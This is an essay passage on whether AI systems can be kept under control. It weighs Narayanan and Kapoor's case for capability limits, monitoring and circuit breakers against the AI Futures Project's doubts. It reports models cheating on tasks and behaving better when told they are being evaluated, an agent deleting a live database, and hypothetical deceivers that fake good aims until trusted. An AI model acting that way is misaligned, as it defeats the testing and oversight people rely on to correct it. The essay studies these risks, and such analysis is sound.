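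Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which AI might get out of control. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence have generally given up on preventing the first step and try to ensure that a powerful system will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they want to stop it from turning into dangerous power. Their methods include giving a program access only to what its job requires, making its actions reversible, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit.

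They also hold that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this is true by construction, because every improvement in AI also improves what people can do with it. The former chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone, but from about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

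Narayanan and Kapoor reply that speed is an advantage in chess, but most real tasks involve so much chance that people already perform near the limit of what is possible. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters especially here because it would let a system use its understanding of people to gain power directly.

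*AI is not normal technology* reports that by May 2026 language models were better forecasters than the median member of the public, and that the Forecasting Research Institute projected they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The essay also cites a controlled study in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most debates. Neither result refutes the predictions yet, because the models are projected only to match the best forecasters, and people have nothing at stake when they change their minds in a debate. But both results make it harder to assume that people are already near the limit in forecasting or persuasion.

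The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, accepts that control is valuable while AI is near human level, but in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* it doubts that control will be enough later. It compares the situation to that of an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer security but still worries about whether its own employees are working for the enemy, because a capable enough insider will find a way round any safeguard. The group concedes that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so the disagreement is largely about how capable AI will become.

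### The paperclip errand

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the fear that an AI will catastrophically misread a command, as a genie might, rests on doubtful assumptions about how organisations adopt technology. A system has to do well at unimportant decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and a system that takes commands too literally would fail. If someone asks a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it.

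This argument improves on the claim that a literal-minded machine would be too stupid to be dangerous, because it depends only on people noticing bad errands, not on what intelligence is. How well it works depends on how often the system goes wrong. A robot that misreads one errand in ten has about a 0.5 percent chance of completing fifty without a mistake (0.9⁵⁰), while a robot that misreads one in a thousand has a 95 percent chance. If the second robot's owners then give it 10,000 important jobs, they should expect about ten misreadings. Testing removes systems that often misunderstand, but it does little about rare misunderstandings unless there are very many tests or they include the unusual situations that cause them.

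The argument also depends on people testing agents before they trust them. Schneier observes that today's agents already have working credentials and can send email, deploy code and move money. Older software usually failed by freezing or crashing, but these agents increasingly fail by continuing to do things their users don't want. The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's live database had not first been shown to be reliable on databases where mistakes would do no harm. Replit responded with a redesign, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but only after the database had been deleted.

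According to the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but in one study 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any such approval. The group also cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. X took it down briefly and put it back, and millions of people kept asking it questions despite such a visible failure.

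Some AI is screened, despite these examples. A doctor can reject a chatbot's advice, so the chatbot has less power than a system that orders treatment directly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that aviation and self-driving car companies have faced strict tests and have lost business or licences over safety. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and the screening they describe is nearly absent from some industries.

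Their later summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that risks arise when people deploy AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 does not fit that view well, because it came from models that OpenAI was still testing, and a test can itself give a system enough access to do harm.

### Systems that pass the errand

Now suppose the robot fully understands that its owner doesn't want stolen paperclips. It will pass the test either because it cares what its owner wants or because it expects trouble if it steals. The test doesn't show which, since the robot brings back paperclips and a receipt either way.

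A system that understands what its owners want but does not always do it may still fail an errand that offers the right temptation. Anyone who had seen o3 only on the set of METR's tasks where it rarely cheated would have thought it reliable. The owners can therefore learn from an errand how the robot behaves when it has about the same opportunities to cheat, but important jobs usually bring new opportunities.

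A system that behaves well until people trust it is harder to catch. Grace describes one that understands its situation and pretends to have the aims its makers want so that they will set it free. Suppose that developers build 100 systems. Twenty are literal-minded and misread one errand in ten, one is a patient deceiver, and the other 79 are reliable. After fifty errands, developers have discarded almost all of the literal-minded systems, but the deceiver remains. It now makes up about 1.25 percent of the systems that people trust, up from 1 percent of the original 100.

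Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this case separately and call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals, that better AI also improves detectors, and that other defences remain if detection fails. In the example, a detector that caught nine deceivers in ten would reduce the deceiver's expected share to about 0.13 percent, but the errand would contribute nothing to that reduction.

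How well such detectors will work is an open question. Developers can already find signs inside a model that it thinks it is being tested, even when it writes nothing about this. But Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less on one task when it was told in one sentence that the task measured how agents behave. A developer who tested it with that sentence and a customer who used it without would have formed quite different opinions of it. Deception can fairly be called an engineering problem in the sense that people can make progress on it, but they may not solve it before they hand over anything important to AI systems. Under commercial pressure, they also have less reason to hold back a system that seems to behave well than one that visibly misbehaves.

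### How the two distinctions combine

The orthogonality thesis separates understanding from motive, since a system may know what people want and not pursue it. Patel, Grace, and Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish ability from influence because even a very intelligent system may have no influence. Müller and Cannon draw a third distinction, between general and instrumental intelligence, which are two kinds of ability. In the table, a system complies if it tries to do what it takes people to want.

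| Understands what people mean? | Complies? | With little power | With great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A helpful assistant | Very useful, but dangerous if it fails to foresee an effect or serves a malicious user |
| Yes | No | A model that knowingly cheats on a test | Most dangerous, because it can anticipate objections and avoid them |
| No | Yes | An agent that deletes the wrong files after a vague request | Dangerous through its mistakes, though it accepts correction |
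| No | No | The boat circling its lagoon | Dangerous wherever its score departs from what people want, as in Wiener's push-button war |

A system can have great power without much understanding. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how search engines sort what people can find out, moderation systems determine what they may say, and credit-scoring models determine who counts as financially trustworthy. Such systems shape decisions even where a person formally has the last word. A credit-scoring model has influence because banks chose to rely on it, and it can work without any understanding of what a loan means to a family. It also can't deliberately hide its errors, so a bank that looks for them has a reasonable chance of finding them.

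How much power a very clever AI would have and what it would want are separate questions. Patel's claim that physicists don't run the world bears only on the first, and Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence could want only paperclips bears only on the second. Someone who expects a disaster has to show both that a system would have the wrong aims and that it would get enough power to act on them. Someone who expects no disaster needs to rule out only one of these, but has to do so for every system that people are likely to build.

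But the two are not independent. By Patel's own account, power comes largely from trust, and people trust those who seem to understand them and do as they ask. A system that understands people but has other aims can therefore gain power without outthinking all of humanity, since it only has to be a good employee for long enough. Patel's point makes this slower route more plausible, even as it makes a sudden seizure of power by a lone genius less so.

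Power can also change whether a system complies. The insurance agent read each claim only while its user could veto its plans. Anyone who watched it then would have put it in the top row of the table and might have given it more freedom on that evidence.
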